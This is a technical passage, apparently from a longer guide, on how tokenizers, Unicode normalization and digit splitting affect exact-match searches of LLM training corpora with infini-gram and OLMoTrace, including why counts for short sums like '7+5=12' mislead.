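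Full-width digits are as wide as a Chinese or Japanese character and are common in East Asian text. The full-width sum "７＋５＝１２" shares no bytes with the ASCII "7+5=12", so an exact search for one doesn't find the other. NFKC normalization converts the whole full-width sum to ASCII, including the plus and equals signs, so the two strings then match.

The key next to the zero on most keyboards produces a hyphen (byte 2D), which people and programs use as a minus sign, but typeset mathematics usually has the true minus sign (bytes E2 88 92). Unicode does not define the two characters as equivalent, so "12-5=7" and "12−5=7" remain different strings under every normalization form. A researcher who searches for additions and subtractions with ordinary keyboard characters may therefore miss a larger share of the subtractions than of the additions, and underestimate how many subtractions the corpus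 contains.

NFKC can also create false matches. It turns a raised 2 into an ordinary 2, so "10²" becomes "102". The Unicode Consortium warns against applying it blindly to arbitrary text. *MoganBert-TR* cites this kind of damage to mathematics and code as the reason for choosing NFC instead.

Some characters look alike but belong to different alphabets. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on text in which a Cyrillic "а" replaced the Latin "a". In UTF-8, the Cyrillic letter is the bytes D0 B0 and the Latin letter is the byte 61, and no Unicode normalization form merges them.

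### Which tokenizers normalize their input

If the tokenizer that built an index also normalizes text, it normalizes the query in the same way, and some of these differences disappear without any effort from the user. Most of the tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared don't normalize Unicode characters at all:

| Tokenizers | Unicode form | Runs of spaces | Zero-width characters |
|---|---|---|---|
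| GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Phi-3, Gemma 2, BLOOM, Comma, Tekken | none | kept | kept |
| ByT5 (reads raw bytes) | none | kept | kept |
| mBERT | none | reduced to one space | changed or removed |
| Qwen 3, Aya | NFC | kept | kept |
| TokenMonster | NFD | kept | kept |
| XGLM | NFKC | reduced to one space | changed or removed |

The comparison does not include Llama 2, but Phi-3's tokenizer is a slightly extended version of Llama 2's and does no Unicode normalization. Infini-gram's public indexes therefore probably count the two versions of "é" separately. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a vocabulary built without normalization can contain two tokens that both look like "é".

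Tokenizers that use the same software can normalize text differently. According to SentencePiece's *Use custom normalization rule*, the program applies a variant of NFKC by default, with extra rules for spaces, but developers can choose another rule or none. Phi-3, Gemma 2 and XGLM all split text the way SentencePiece does, but of the three, only XGLM uses NFKC. The tokenizer's model file includes the chosen rule, so a researcher can check it there. Developers can also write their own replacements. For example, one line in a table would turn every minus sign into a hyphen.

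Text may also change before it reaches the tokenizer. The MoganBert-TR cleaning pipeline first converts all line endings to one kind, then applies NFC and removes soft hyphens and invisible control characters. It then turns every kind of space into an ordinary one and reduces runs of spaces to one. The tokenizer's own normalization is switched off because the text is already clean. Unlike an index of the cleaned text, an index of the original web pages would contain differences that were removed before training.

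### An exact count as a lower limit

Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used infini-gram to count how often sentences from six well-known novels occur in the training data of two model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, and tested whether a model predicts a sentence better when it occurs more often. For sentences with ordinary numbers of copies, the effect was very weak (a rank correlation of about −0.08, where −1 would be a perfect correlation). It became strong only above roughly a thousand copies, where the sentences are so famous that the effect of repetition can't be separated from the effect of fame.

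Nik Khah treats each count as a lower bound. A copy with different punctuation, a curly quotation mark or a line break in another place has different tokens, so the count can be too low but not too high. This holds for sentences long enough to belong to only one book. A short string such as "7+5=12" can have spurious matches, so its count is not a lower bound on how often the sum appears. Counts for OLMo-2 are also likely to be low because the index doesn't cover the last stage of the models' pretraining.

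Nik Khah tested how long a query can be by extending twelve passages from the middle of the novels, word by word, from 6 to 40 words. Most kept the same number of matches, which suggests that the matches come from complete copies of the novels. Some lost about 90% or more of their matches somewhere past 25 words, where the copies start to differ in formatting. One lost all its matches by the tenth word. Paragraphs of about 140 words usually had no matches. The study therefore uses sentences of 10 to 16 words.

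A count that stays steady as the query gets longer shows that the copies found so far match one another, but the search may have missed other copies. If half of the copies have a curly apostrophe in the third word, they are missing from every count, so the count stays steady. Most copies with hard line breaks would stop matching before the query reached 13 words.

The sentences with no matches give some idea of how often this happens. Nik Khah is certain that both corpora contain many copies of all six novels. In the larger of two random samples, 585 sentences had at least one match in OLMo-2's main training corpus, but 49, or about one in thirteen, had none. Some of the 49 may contain an unusual spelling from the edition Nik Khah used, but it seems unlikely that a corpus with many copies of the novels would lack all 49 in every form. In the smaller sample, the smallest OLMo-2 model predicted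 the 13 sentences with no matches better, at the median, than those with matches. This would make sense if the model had been trained on them in another format, but 13 sentences are too few to show that.

A count of zero can also mean that the search failed, for example because the server was down or the program sent a badly formed query. Nik Khah begins every batch of queries with "It is a truth universally acknowledged", the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice*, which are certainly in the corpus. If that query returns zero, the program doesn't save the results. This check catches a broken connection, but it can't detect a curly apostrophe in another query.

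Missed copies are harder to allow for when a study compares two counts. One sentence from *Moby Dick* occurred about a hundred times in OLMo-2's corpus and about ten times in Pythia's. Both counts are lower limits, but the true ratio could be smaller than ten if hard line breaks are more common in Pythia's copies, or larger if they are more common in OLMo-2's. Nik Khah compares sentences only with others from the same novel, which removes the effect of formatting differences that apply equally to a whole book, but not the effect of apostrophes and line breaks, which vary from sentence to sentence. Random errors of this kind pull a correlation towards zero, so errors in the counts may partly explain why the correlation of −0.08 is so small.

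## When the index and the model use different tokenizers

Eleven of the thirteen indexes in Infini-gram's online service use the Llama-2 tokenizer, including every index of OLMo 2's training data. OLMo 2 uses a different tokenizer. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) explain in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that they took its vocabulary from cl100k, which OpenAI developed for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The *index tokenizer*, which prepares text for searching, therefore differs from the *model tokenizer*, which prepared the text for training.

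Someone who types in a phrase can mostly ignore the difference between tokenizers, because the engine tokenizes the phrase the same way as the corpus. The difference matters to anyone who measures matches in tokens, compares the index's probabilities with the model's, or passes the model's token IDs to the engine.

### Why OLMo 2's data has no index in OLMo 2's tokens

The likely reason is infini-gram's two-byte limit of 65,535 vocabulary entries. Llama-2's 32,000 tokens and GPT-2's 50,000 fit within that limit. But cl100k has about 100,000, according to *Towards Linguistically-Aware and Language-Independent Tokenization for Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). OLMo 3 kept OLMo 2's tokenizer under a new name, according to a comment in OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.data.mixes*. A miniature OLMo 3 test model on Hugging Face has room for 100,278 tokens.

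The OLMo models before OLMo 2 used a modified version of the tokenizer from GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model. The infini-gram package has three built-in tokenizers, named "gpt2", "llama" and "olmo". The "olmo" tokenizer is presumably the one used before OLMo 2, since the OLMo 2 tokenizer would not fit.

Infini-gram's guide to building indexes still includes the limit, although the developers have updated other pages of the documentation to list a model from March 2025. The limit is a design choice rather than a property of suffix arrays. Tokengrams, a similar Python package, accepts tokens of either two or four bytes.

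Storing each token in more bytes might not make the index much larger. Walsh and colleagues count 3.90 trillion tokens in OLMo 2's main training data, while infini-gram's index of the same 3.08 billion documents has 4.58 trillion Llama-2 tokens. If the 3.90 trillion tokens were counted with OLMo 2's tokenizer, an index with four-byte tokens and five-byte pointers would take about 35 terabytes, compared with 32 for the existing one.

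Other recent models have the same problem. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares vocabularies of 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, the largest of which is GPT-4o's. Llama 3's vocabulary, like OLMo 2's, builds on the one used by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The vocabularies of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 are all too large for an index that stores each token in two bytes.

### What carries over from one tokenizer to the other

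If a search of Llama-2 tokens finds a phrase, the phrase is in the corpus, whichever tokenizer the model used. Often the model's tokenizer would also split the phrase the same way in the corpus and in the model's output. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) points out that byte-pair tokens don't cross the spaces between words, so a tokenizer always splits the same space-delimited word in the same way. For example, OLMo 2's tokenizer turns both copies of "University of Washington" into the same tokens if each copy has a space on both sides. If one copy follows a bracket or precedes a comma, its tokens may differ.

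A match in the index still doesn't prove that the model was trained on the phrase in one piece, or at all. Walsh and colleagues trained OLMo 2 on sequences of 4,096 tokens, and a phrase can be split between two of them. For the later "mid-training" stage, they drew samples of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens from a larger pool. The index covers the pool, so it can contain documents that no sample included.

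Probabilities are harder to compare across tokenizers than occurrence counts. Infini-gram can work as a simple language model that predicts the next token from counts. In the Pile validation set, "processing" follows 76 of the 257 occurrences of "natural language", a probability of 29.6%. Suppose another tokenizer splits "processing" into "▁process" and "ing", and "▁process" follows "natural language" 90 times, including cases like "processor". The probability of "▁process" is then 90/257, or 35.0%, and the probability that "ing" follows it is 76/90, or 84.4%. Multiplying the two gives the same 29.6% for the whole word, so a researcher can compare the two tokenizers' whole-word probabilities but not their next-token probabilities.

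Liu, Min and colleagues needed next-token probabilities that matched their models', because they combined the two:

*P*(next token) = λ · *P*<sub>index</sub>(next token) + (1 − λ) · *P*<sub>model</sub>(next token),

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The formula makes sense only if both terms refer to the same token. They therefore built three versions of their indexes of the Pile and RedPajama. One used the tokenizer that GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J share, one used Llama-2's, and one used that of SILO, a family of models trained on permissively licensed text.

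They also warn against comparing *perplexity*, a measure of a model's average uncertainty per token, between models with different tokenizers. Suppose two models each give a text a probability of 2<sup>−700</sup>. If the first model's tokenizer splits the text into 100 tokens, that model's perplexity is 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128. If the second model's tokenizer splits it into 125, that model's perplexity is 2<sup>5.6</sup>, or about 49. The second model looks much better, but both models predicted the text equally well.

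The length of the longest match also depends on the tokenizer. For each token in a text, Liu, Min and colleagues found the longest run of tokens that ends just before it and occurs in the corpus. They call this run's length plus one the "effective *n*". In human-written text, the effective *n* had a median of 7 and a mean of 9.1, counted in Llama-2 tokens.

When Llama-2 7B generated text by always choosing its most likely token, the index's accuracy in predicting that text dropped sharply at effective *n* of 20, 24, 28 and 32. The team suspects that the way the model encodes each token's position causes these drops. An index built with a different tokenizer would probably have hidden the pattern, because 20 of the model's tokens might be 18 index tokens in one passage and 23 in another.

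### Token numbers from the wrong tokenizer

A token number identifies a piece of text only within a particular vocabulary. The Llama-2 numbers for "natural language processing" (5613, 4086, 9068) stand for three unrelated pieces of text in Infini-gram's GPT-2 index of the Pile validation set. Searching that index for these numbers would count the unrelated sequence and most likely return zero. The search would not produce an error message, because all three numbers are valid in GPT-2's vocabulary.

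It is easy to search a Llama-2 index with OLMo 2's token numbers by mistake, because a program that runs OLMo 2 already has the model's output in that form. About two-thirds of OLMo 2's token numbers are too high to be in Llama-2's vocabulary, so they can't match anything in the index, and the rest can match the wrong text.

Users could spot the problem in the online service's list of searched tokens, but Infini-gram's Python package doesn't return one. The safe way is to turn the model's tokens back into text and then tokenize that text with the index tokenizer.

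### What "50 tokens" means in two tokenizers

Infini-gram's documentation gives the size of two collections under two tokenizers each:

| Collection | Documents | Llama-2 tokens | Tokens in the other index | Extra Llama-2 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma v1.6 sample | 13,095,416 | 9.18 billion | 8.04 billion (OLMo) | 14.2% |
| Pile validation set | 214,670 | 393.8 million | 383.3 million (GPT-2) | 2.7% |

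Many studies treat a match as significant only if it reaches a fixed number of tokens. On average, a passage that just reaches the threshold in OLMo or GPT-2 tokens has this many Llama-2 tokens:

| Threshold in the other tokenizer | Llama-2 tokens, from OLMo (Dolma sample) | Llama-2 tokens, from GPT-2 (Pile validation) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 14.8 | 13.4 |
| 32 | 36.5 | 32.9 |
| 50 | 57.1 | 51.4 |

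A 50-token minimum for copied passages is looser in Llama-2 tokens than in OLMo tokens, because 50 Llama-2 tokens cover only as much text as about 44 OLMo tokens. A copied passage of 46 OLMo tokens would fall short of the minimum, but the same passage would be about 52 or 53 Llama-2 tokens long and would pass.

The 32-token windows that Prashanth and colleagues used for Pythia are affected in much the same way. Pythia uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer, from which the older OLMo tokenizer derives, so a window covering the same amount of text in a Llama-2 index would have about 36 or 37 tokens.

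These conversions are averages, and the ratio varies with the kind of text. The web pages in OLMo 2's main training data have 17% more tokens in the Llama-2 index than Walsh and colleagues counted for the same documents. The rest of the data, mostly code, academic papers and mathematics, has 23% more. A threshold converted with the web ratio would therefore be slightly too loose for code and mathematics. These differences come partly from numbers, because the two tokenizers split digits differently.

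Special tokens can produce larger differences in individual passages. The OLMo tokenizers have single tokens for the placeholders that replaced phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses in early versions of Dolma. Llama-2's tokenizer splits each placeholder into several tokens, all of which count towards a length threshold.

Measuring length in words or characters avoids converting between tokenizers. For example, Nik Khah's range of 10 to 16 words per sentence means the same length in the OLMo-2 and Pythia corpora. A byte index such as infini-gram mini has no tokenizer, so its match lengths don't depend on one.

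### How OLMoTrace chooses what to highlight

OLMoTrace handles the tokenizer mismatch by retokenizing the text of each model response with Llama-2's tokenizer before highlighting matches. It then looks for *maximal matching spans*, which are runs of tokens that occur in the training data and are not part of a longer run that also occurs there.

OLMoTrace needs only one search for each starting point in a response, because the index is sorted. Infini-gram's lead developer estimates in a blog post, *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), that looking up every possible span in a 450-token response would need 97 million disk reads and take about 20 minutes.

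The toy corpus from earlier, "a cat saw a bat" and "a cat ran off", shows why. Suppose a model writes "a cat saw a dog". The engine searches for the whole sentence and doesn't find it. But the search ends at the place in the sorted list where the sentence would belong, between "a cat saw a bat" and "a cat ran off". The longest match must be with one of these two neighbours. The first shares four tokens with the sentence and the second shares two, so the longest match from this starting point is "a cat saw a". The engine does the same from every later word:

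| Starting word | Longest match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a | a cat saw a | kept |
| cat | cat saw a | dropped, inside the first match |
| saw | saw a | dropped, inside the first match |
| a | a | dropped, inside the first match |
| dog | none | – |

Two more rules apply before the engine drops the shorter spans. Liu (2025), in *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*, a doctoral dissertation, gives them as pseudocode:

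- **Whole words.** A span must start with a token that begins a word, and the next token after the span must also begin a word. If the tokenizer splits "cathedral" into "▁cat", "hed" and "ral", and the corpus has only "the cat", the engine shortens the match "the cat" to "the".
- **Periods and line breaks.** A span may contain a period token or a line-break token only at its end. The engine removes tokens from the end of a match until this is true.

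According to the blog post, the developers added these rules because spans that broke them looked odd on the screen. The rules cause a problem for research. If a model copies a paragraph of eight sentences, OLMoTrace treats it as at least eight spans, so the longest span is a poor measure of how much text the model copied in one go. An abbreviation such as "Dr." or the point in a decimal number can also end a span early.

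OLMoTrace then removes most of the spans. It multiplies the training-data frequencies of each span's tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues call this product the *span unigram probability*, which is low for spans that are long or contain rare tokens. For a response of *L* tokens, the tool keeps the 0.05 × *L* (rounded up) spans with the lowest probabilities. In the team's test set of 98 conversations, the average response had 458 tokens, which allows 23 spans. The remaining spans had a mean length of 10.4 Llama-2 tokens, or roughly nine OLMo 2 tokens if the 17% difference holds for such text.

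The team first ranked spans by length. Switching to unigram probability raised the share of top-listed documents that GPT-4o judged relevant from 57.1% to 64.3%, but it made the ranking depend more on the tokenizer. A word that is one token with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 multiplies the span's unigram probability by 10<sup>−5</sup>. If a tokenizer splits the same word into three tokens, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, the factor is 10<sup>−9</sup>. The span is then more likely to be kept, even though the text and the number of copies are the same.

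OLMoTrace then retrieves up to ten passages for each remaining span and merges overlapping spans into one highlight. A merged highlight can wrongly suggest that the whole phrase appears in the training data. Suppose "she walked slowly to the" and "to the old harbour" are both maximal matches, and the tool highlights "she walked slowly to the old harbour". If that whole phrase were in the training data, the engine would have found it as a single match and dropped the two shorter ones. A merged highlight is therefore always longer than any single match behind it, so anyone who wants to quote it as copied text should check the documents first.

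Text without a highlight may also have matches, because the filter keeps only about one span for every twenty tokens. A highlighted span may match an irrelevant document. In the blog post's example, a model writes "Celine Dion has been involved in philanthropy", and the matching document may say "has been involved in philanthropy" about someone else. To put relevant documents first, OLMoTrace ranks them with BM25, a standard formula that gives more weight to rare shared words. The ranking doesn't change which spans count as matches.

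### Familiar text in unfamiliar tokens

Searching an index for a model's raw token IDs can miss matching text even when the index and the model use the same tokenizer. A tokenizer turns a text into one standard sequence, its *canonical tokenization*, but a model produces tokens one at a time and can spell the same text with different tokens. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) defines a *non-canonical tokenization* of a text as any other token sequence that decodes to that text.

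If the vocabulary has the tokens "c", "a", "t", "ca", "at" and "cat", the word "cat" has four tokenizations:

1. cat
2. ca, t
3. c, at
4. c, a, t

A text of *k* characters has *k* − 1 gaps between them, and each gap may or may not be a token boundary. If every token consists of whole characters, the text has at most 2<sup>*k*−1</sup> tokenizations, or about 8.4 million for the 24 characters of "University of Washington". The actual number is much smaller because most of the possible pieces are not in the vocabulary, but *Broken Tokens?* notes that it still grows exponentially with the length of the text.

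Non-canonical token sequences can also arise where a prompt ends, even when the index and the model share a tokenizer. If a user's prompt stops after "Washing" and the model adds "ton", the conversation contains the word as two tokens, whereas the tokenizer might have used one for the whole word. The corpus index contains only the canonical form, so a search for the two-token sequence would miss ordinary copies of "Washington".

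OLMoTrace solves this problem by turning the output back into text and tokenizing it again. It tokenizes the whole response before selecting spans, and this order matters. If a researcher instead cut out 50 of the model's tokens and tokenized that fragment, it might start or end in the middle of a word. Llama-2's tokenizer would also put a "▁" at the front of every fragment, whether or not the response had a space there. Tokenizing the whole response first adds a "▁" only to its first word.

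The effect of non-canonical tokens on the model is less clear. A model trained only on canonical tokenizations never saw the sequence "▁Washing", "ton" for this word, even if the word occurred a million times. Yet *Broken Tokens?* tested models on a range of tasks using different tokenizations of the same input and found that their performance was robust to the change. Models can evidently connect an unfamiliar token sequence to text they know in another form.

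The 2026 paper found that this robustness varies between languages. To make every tokenization of a text equally likely, it maps all of them in a diagram and weights each choice of token by the number of ways to tokenize the rest. For "cat", which has four tokenizations, the sampler starts with "c" half the time, because "at" can be tokenized in two ways, and with "ca" or "cat" a quarter of the time each. This is a severe test because most possible tokenizations of a long text cut words into many odd pieces.

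Both papers changed the tokens that models read, so their results don't show how often models write non-canonical tokens. Solving a task from oddly split text is also easier in one respect than reciting a stored passage, because the model needs only the meaning, not the exact wording. Prashanth and colleagues found that Pythia was less likely to memorize variant tokenizations of common strings, which suggests that recitation depends more closely on the exact tokens than solving a task does.

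The choice of tokens also affects estimates of how likely a model is to produce a text. Several studies cited in *Broken Tokens?* argue that the probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenizations. A test that scores only the canonical tokenization therefore gives a lower limit on that probability. If a model assigns 60% probability to the canonical tokenization of a passage and 5% to all others combined, the passage will appear 65% of the time, and a search of the decoded text will find the same corpus match in every case.

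## How numbers are written and split into tokens

Numbers are harder to search for than sentences. The string "12" also occurs in "128" and "3.12", tokenizers split long numbers by different rules, and people write the same sum in dozens of ways. A search for one sum can therefore match other sums and miss most copies of the one intended.

### Rules for splitting digits

Plain byte-pair encoding treats digits like letters and merges neighbours that often occur together. Most newer tokenizers restrict these merges with *pretokenization*, a fixed rule that cuts the text into pieces before any merging. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, explains that learned tokens never cross these cuts. If the rule cuts after every digit, each digit gets its own token.

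llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers, includes the rules of dozens of tokenizers in its file *llama-vocab.cpp*. In the patterns in that file, `\p{N}` stands for any number character.

| Rule | Pattern | 1234567 becomes | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| one digit per token | `\p{N}` | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 | Qwen 2 and 3.5, Grok 2, Mistral's Tekken |
| groups of up to three, from the left | `\p{N}{1,3}` | 123 456 7 | Llama 3, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o, MiniMax M2 |
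| groups of three, from the right | several steps | 1 234 567 | Arcee Trinity, Tiny Aya |
| irregular pieces | ` ?\p{N}+` | depends on the vocabulary | GPT-2, the first OLMo |

New models still differ in how they split numbers. According to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026), Qwen3.8 gives each digit its own token, while MiniMax-M3.1-Flash puts up to three digits in one token. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a model family from Japan, describes a tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits and doesn't apply Unicode normalization, so full-width digits stay distinct from ordinary ones.

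Developers also change the rule for splitting numbers between versions of a model. Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, note that older Llama models used one token per digit and that Llama 3.1 groups up to three digits. OLMo's tokenizer changed from splitting numbers into irregular pieces to grouping their digits. *Benford's Curse* (2025) lists OLMo 2 7B among the models with multi-digit tokens and shows how such a tokenizer splits 2718281.828459045 into 271, 828, 1, the point, 828, 459 and 045. The grouping restarts after the point, and the number takes 7 tokens instead of the 17 it would take with single digits.

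Irregular splits are the hardest to predict. *Learning Multi-Step Reasoning by Solving Arithmetic Tasks* (Wang and Lu, 2023) found that the tokenizer of RoBERTa, an English model from 2019, keeps "520" whole but splits "521" into "5" and "21". A search for "21" in an index built with this tokenizer can match the end of "521", but a search for "20" can't match the end of "520". The pattern in the last row of the table also lets a number's first token include the space before the number. "21" then normally gets a different token after a space than after a bracket, so the same search for "21" could count "521" and miss "aged 21".

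Most of Infini-gram's online indexes use the Llama-2 tokenizer, which splits numbers into single digits. The two built with the GPT-2 and older OLMo tokenizers split numbers into irregular pieces. None of the indexes splits numbers into groups of three digits, as the tokenizer used for OLMo 2's training data does.

Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, chose to group digits from the right because this gives each three-digit token a consistent place value, which earlier work had found to help models with arithmetic. Their first version of the rule took minutes on some documents with very long strings of digits. The replacement caps each run at 510 digits. It splits numbers up to that length in the same way as the first version, but may group longer ones, such as a page of the digits of pi, differently.

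The direction of grouping determines which longer numbers can produce a spurious match. These are the results of searching for shorter numbers in a text that contains only 1234567, ignoring any "▁" at the start of the query:

| Query | One digit per token | Groups from the left | Groups from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123456 | match | match | no match |
| 234567 | match | no match | match |
| 567 | match | no match | match |
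| 345 | match | no match | no match |

A search for a number's tokens can match part of a longer number. The match can be at the beginning if the tokenizer groups digits from the left, at the end if it groups them from the right, and anywhere if each digit is its own token.

### Searching six documents for "7+5=12"

Suppose a corpus has six short documents, five of which state that seven plus five is twelve. We search it with three indexes: one that makes each digit a token, one that groups digits from the left into tokens of up to three, and one that uses bytes as tokens. The query has no "▁" at the start.

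| Document | Single-digit index | Three-digit-group index | Byte index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7+5=12 | match | match | match |
| 7 + 5 = 12 | hidden match | hidden match | hidden match |
| (7+5=12) | match | match | match |
| 117+5=122 | **spurious match** | correctly ignored | **spurious match** |
| 7+5=12.0 | match | match | match |
| seven plus five is twelve | hidden match | hidden match | hidden match |
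| **Count** | **4** | **3** | **4** |

The correct count is 5. The single-digit and byte indexes come closer to it than the grouped index only because their errors partly cancel. They miss two copies and include one match that doesn't belong. The two indexes give the same count because every character of this query is its own token in the single-digit index.

Grouping digits into tokens prevents a search for "7+5=12" from matching "117+5=122", but it doesn't prevent false matches with decimals. The equation "7.7+5=12.7" contains the tokens 7, +, 5, =, 12 in a row because the decimal points separate them from the remaining digits, so all three indexes would count it as a match.

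The document "7+5=12.0" states the correct sum and is a valid match, but the search didn't check what came after the 12, so it would also count the false equation "7+5=12.5". The single-digit and byte indexes would also count "7+5=123".

A byte index avoids the question of how to split digits, but the corpus being searched may not have one. Xu and colleagues built byte indexes for the Pile, DCLM-baseline and three collections of web pages from early 2025. DCLM-baseline makes up about 96% of the documents in OLMo 2's main training data. The remaining 133 million documents are mostly code, academic papers and mathematics, where arithmetic is probably more common than on ordinary web pages.

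### When the query starts with a lone "▁"

The "▁" that Llama-2's tokenizer puts before a query usually becomes part of the first word's token. With a number it can't, because each digit has to stand alone. "7+5=12" therefore becomes seven tokens:

▁ 7 + 5 = 1 2

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) shows that Mistral's and Phi's tokenizers also split the number 9 into two tokens, a space and a digit, while Gemma's and Qwen's use one token.

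The extra token changes two rows of the single-digit column. The search now correctly excludes "117+5=122", where the 7 follows a 1, but it also misses "(7+5=12)", where the 7 follows a bracket. The count drops from 4 to 2, with no spurious matches and three hidden matches. The search would also miss the sum at the start of a later line or after the dollar sign that opens a formula in LaTeX, the typesetting language of most mathematical papers.

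The "▁" marks only the left edge of the query, so a match can still continue into a longer number on the right. In a single-digit index, for example, "7+5" matches the start of "7+50=57". This is a bigger problem when a researcher wants to know whether a model learned a wrong answer, such as "10/4=2", from its training data. In all three kinds of index, that query also matches every copy of the correct equation "10/4=2.5".

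Adding a character after the number in a search query stops it from matching longer numbers that start with the same digits. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), which has language models choose among numbered options, adds a closing bracket after each number for a similar reason. With one digit per token, options 1 and 10 start with the same token, and the bracket marks where each number ends. In a corpus search, however, a query that ends in a bracket misses every copy where the number is followed by a space, a comma or a line break.

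Infini-gram's documentation does not specify whether the online service keeps or removes a lone "▁" before searching, but the list of tokens in the reply shows which it did. If the list for "7+5=12" has seven tokens, the service kept the "▁" and the left edge is closed; if it has six, the service removed it and the left edge is open. Users can also choose either version by sending token IDs instead of text, as the Infini-gram Python package always requires. A published count for a short sum is hard to interpret without its tokens, because the two versions can return very different counts.

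### Why the count for a short sum isn't a lower limit

Counting matches in the training data gives a safe lower limit on how often a sentence from a novel appears there. It doesn't for "7+5=12", because the same characters can be part of many other true sums, such as "117+5=122".

These sums all have the form *a* + 5 = *s*, where *a* ends in 7 and *s* begins with 12:

- With three digits, there is only 117 + 5 = 122.
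- With four digits, there are 10, from 1197 + 5 = 1202 to 1287 + 5 = 1292.
- With five digits, there are 100, from 11997 + 5 = 12002 to 12987 + 5 = 12992.

A computer-generated file that adds 5 to every number below 100,000 contains the sum 7 + 5 once, but it contains the string "7+5=12" 112 times, because the string also appears inside longer sums such as "117+5=122". Text written by people probably has many more small sums than large ones, so a string search should overcount less there. But synthetic exercises can be a large part of the arithmetic in a corpus.

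Numbers without an equation around them have the same problem. If a corpus had *N* random digits in long runs, a particular string of *k* digits would occur in a single-digit or byte index about

*N* / 10<sup>*k*</sup> times

by chance. With 100 billion such digits, a six-digit string would turn up about 100,000 times and a twelve-digit string about 0.1 times. The 31 digits of 2<sup>100</sup> would almost never appear by accident, so a match for them is about as informative as a match for a long sentence. Real digits aren't random. As *Benford's Curse* points out, numbers in real data tend to start with small digits, so a query such as "123" will have more chance matches than the formula predicts, and "987" probably fewer.

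Hidden matches lower the count at the same time, so without other evidence, the count for a short sum could be higher or lower than the number of times the corpus states it.

### Commas, points and zeros

A thousands separator changes the characters of a number and can also change how the tokenizer groups its digits. The table shows some ways in which the digits of 1234 can appear:

| Text | One digit per token | Groups from the left | Groups from the right |
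|---|---|---|---|
| 1234 | 1 2 3 4 | 123 4 | 1 234 |
| 1,234 | 1 , 2 3 4 | 1 , 234 | 1 , 234 |
| 01234 | 0 1 2 3 4 | 012 34 | 01 234 |
| 1234.0 | 1 2 3 4 . 0 | 123 4 . 0 | 1 234 . 0 |

An exact search for "1234" does not find "1,234". If a tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, the two strings also have different number tokens. *Tokenization counts* gives the example of 8302080, which the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tokenizers split into 830, 208 and 0. With commas, the number is split into 8, 302 and 080, separated by comma tokens, so the two versions share no number tokens.

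Commas also create false matches that digit grouping would otherwise prevent. A search for 234 counts "1,234" because the comma makes "234" a separate token. The comma may not be a thousands separator. In "(1,234)" it may separate two coordinates, and in German or French text "1,234" usually means the decimal that English writers write as "1.234". German writers use a point to separate thousands, so their "1.234" is the English "1,234". Other writers put a space between the groups, and programmers may write 1_234. A researcher has to read the surrounding text to know which number a match refers to.

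Zeros that don't change a number's value still change the string. A search for "0.5" misses numbers that start with ".5", and a search for "12.50" misses "12.5". A search for "12.5" finds "12.50", but also "12.57". Whether a search for "7" matches the date "07/05" depends on the index. It matches if the index stores single digits or bytes, but not if it groups up to three digits, because "07" is then one token. Grouping therefore helps someone looking for the number 7 in arithmetic but makes it harder to find dates in July.

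### Words, operators and formulas

Arithmetic in training data often isn't written as an equation. Dietz and Klakow trained and tested a model on exercises in several forms, including these:

- What is 42 divided by 6?
- What is 324 times 87332?
- 8921 plus 45 is
- Calculate 837 + 32.

A corpus could contain thousands of arithmetic exercises in which the answer follows as a separate piece of text, with no equals sign, and a search for "42/6=7" would find none of them. Numbers written in words add more variation, such as "one hundred and seventeen" or "one hundred seventeen", and "a dozen" in place of "twelve".

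Operators vary as much as numbers do:

| Meaning | Ways to write it |
|---|---|
| 7 times 5 | 7×5, `7*5`, 7x5, 7·5, `7\times 5`, `7\cdot 5` |
| 35 divided by 5 | 35÷5, 35/5, 35:5, `35\div 5`, `\frac{35}{5}` |
| 2 to the power of 10 | `2^10`, `2**10`, `2^{10}`, 2¹⁰ |
| one half | 1/2, ½, `\frac{1}{2}`, `\frac12`, 0.5, 50% |

Unicode normalization doesn't merge the multiplication signs. NFKC expands "½" to "1⁄2", but this uses a special fraction slash, so it still doesn't match the "1/2" that people type. It also turns "1½" into "11⁄2", which looks like eleven halves.

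A product of two large numbers can be written as 60 different strings by combining five options for the thousands separator (including none), the six multiplication signs in the table, and the choice of whether to put spaces around the symbols. Writing the calculation in words, using other languages or swapping the two factors adds more.

In LaTeX, a comma inside a number often has braces around it, as in `1{,}234`, to prevent an unwanted space. In the competition problem that Liu and colleagues traced with OLMoTrace, the tool matched the calculation, which starts with `\binom{10}{4}` and ends with "= 210", because the model and the training document used the same LaTeX notation. The tool would not have matched "C(10,4) = 210", which states the same result.

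Converting web pages to plain text can also damage formulas. If a program drops the formatting that raises an exponent, 2<sup>100</sup> becomes "2100". On websites that use Markdown, a simple formatting language, a pair of asterisks marks italics, so "7\*5\*2=70" can lose both asterisks and become "752=70". A search that includes the asterisks can't find the calculation in the converted text.

Neighbouring symbols can also cause missed matches in token indexes. Most of the patterns in llama.cpp keep a run of punctuation together, so "=-" in "5-12=-7" may be a single token. If it is, a search for the full equation still finds it, but a search for the question alone, "5-12=", does not, because the query ends with the token "=" where the text has "=-". The same query would find "5-12= -7", where a space follows the equals sign. Searches for questions with negative answers can therefore miss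 more than searches for questions with positive ones.

### Sums in tables and columns

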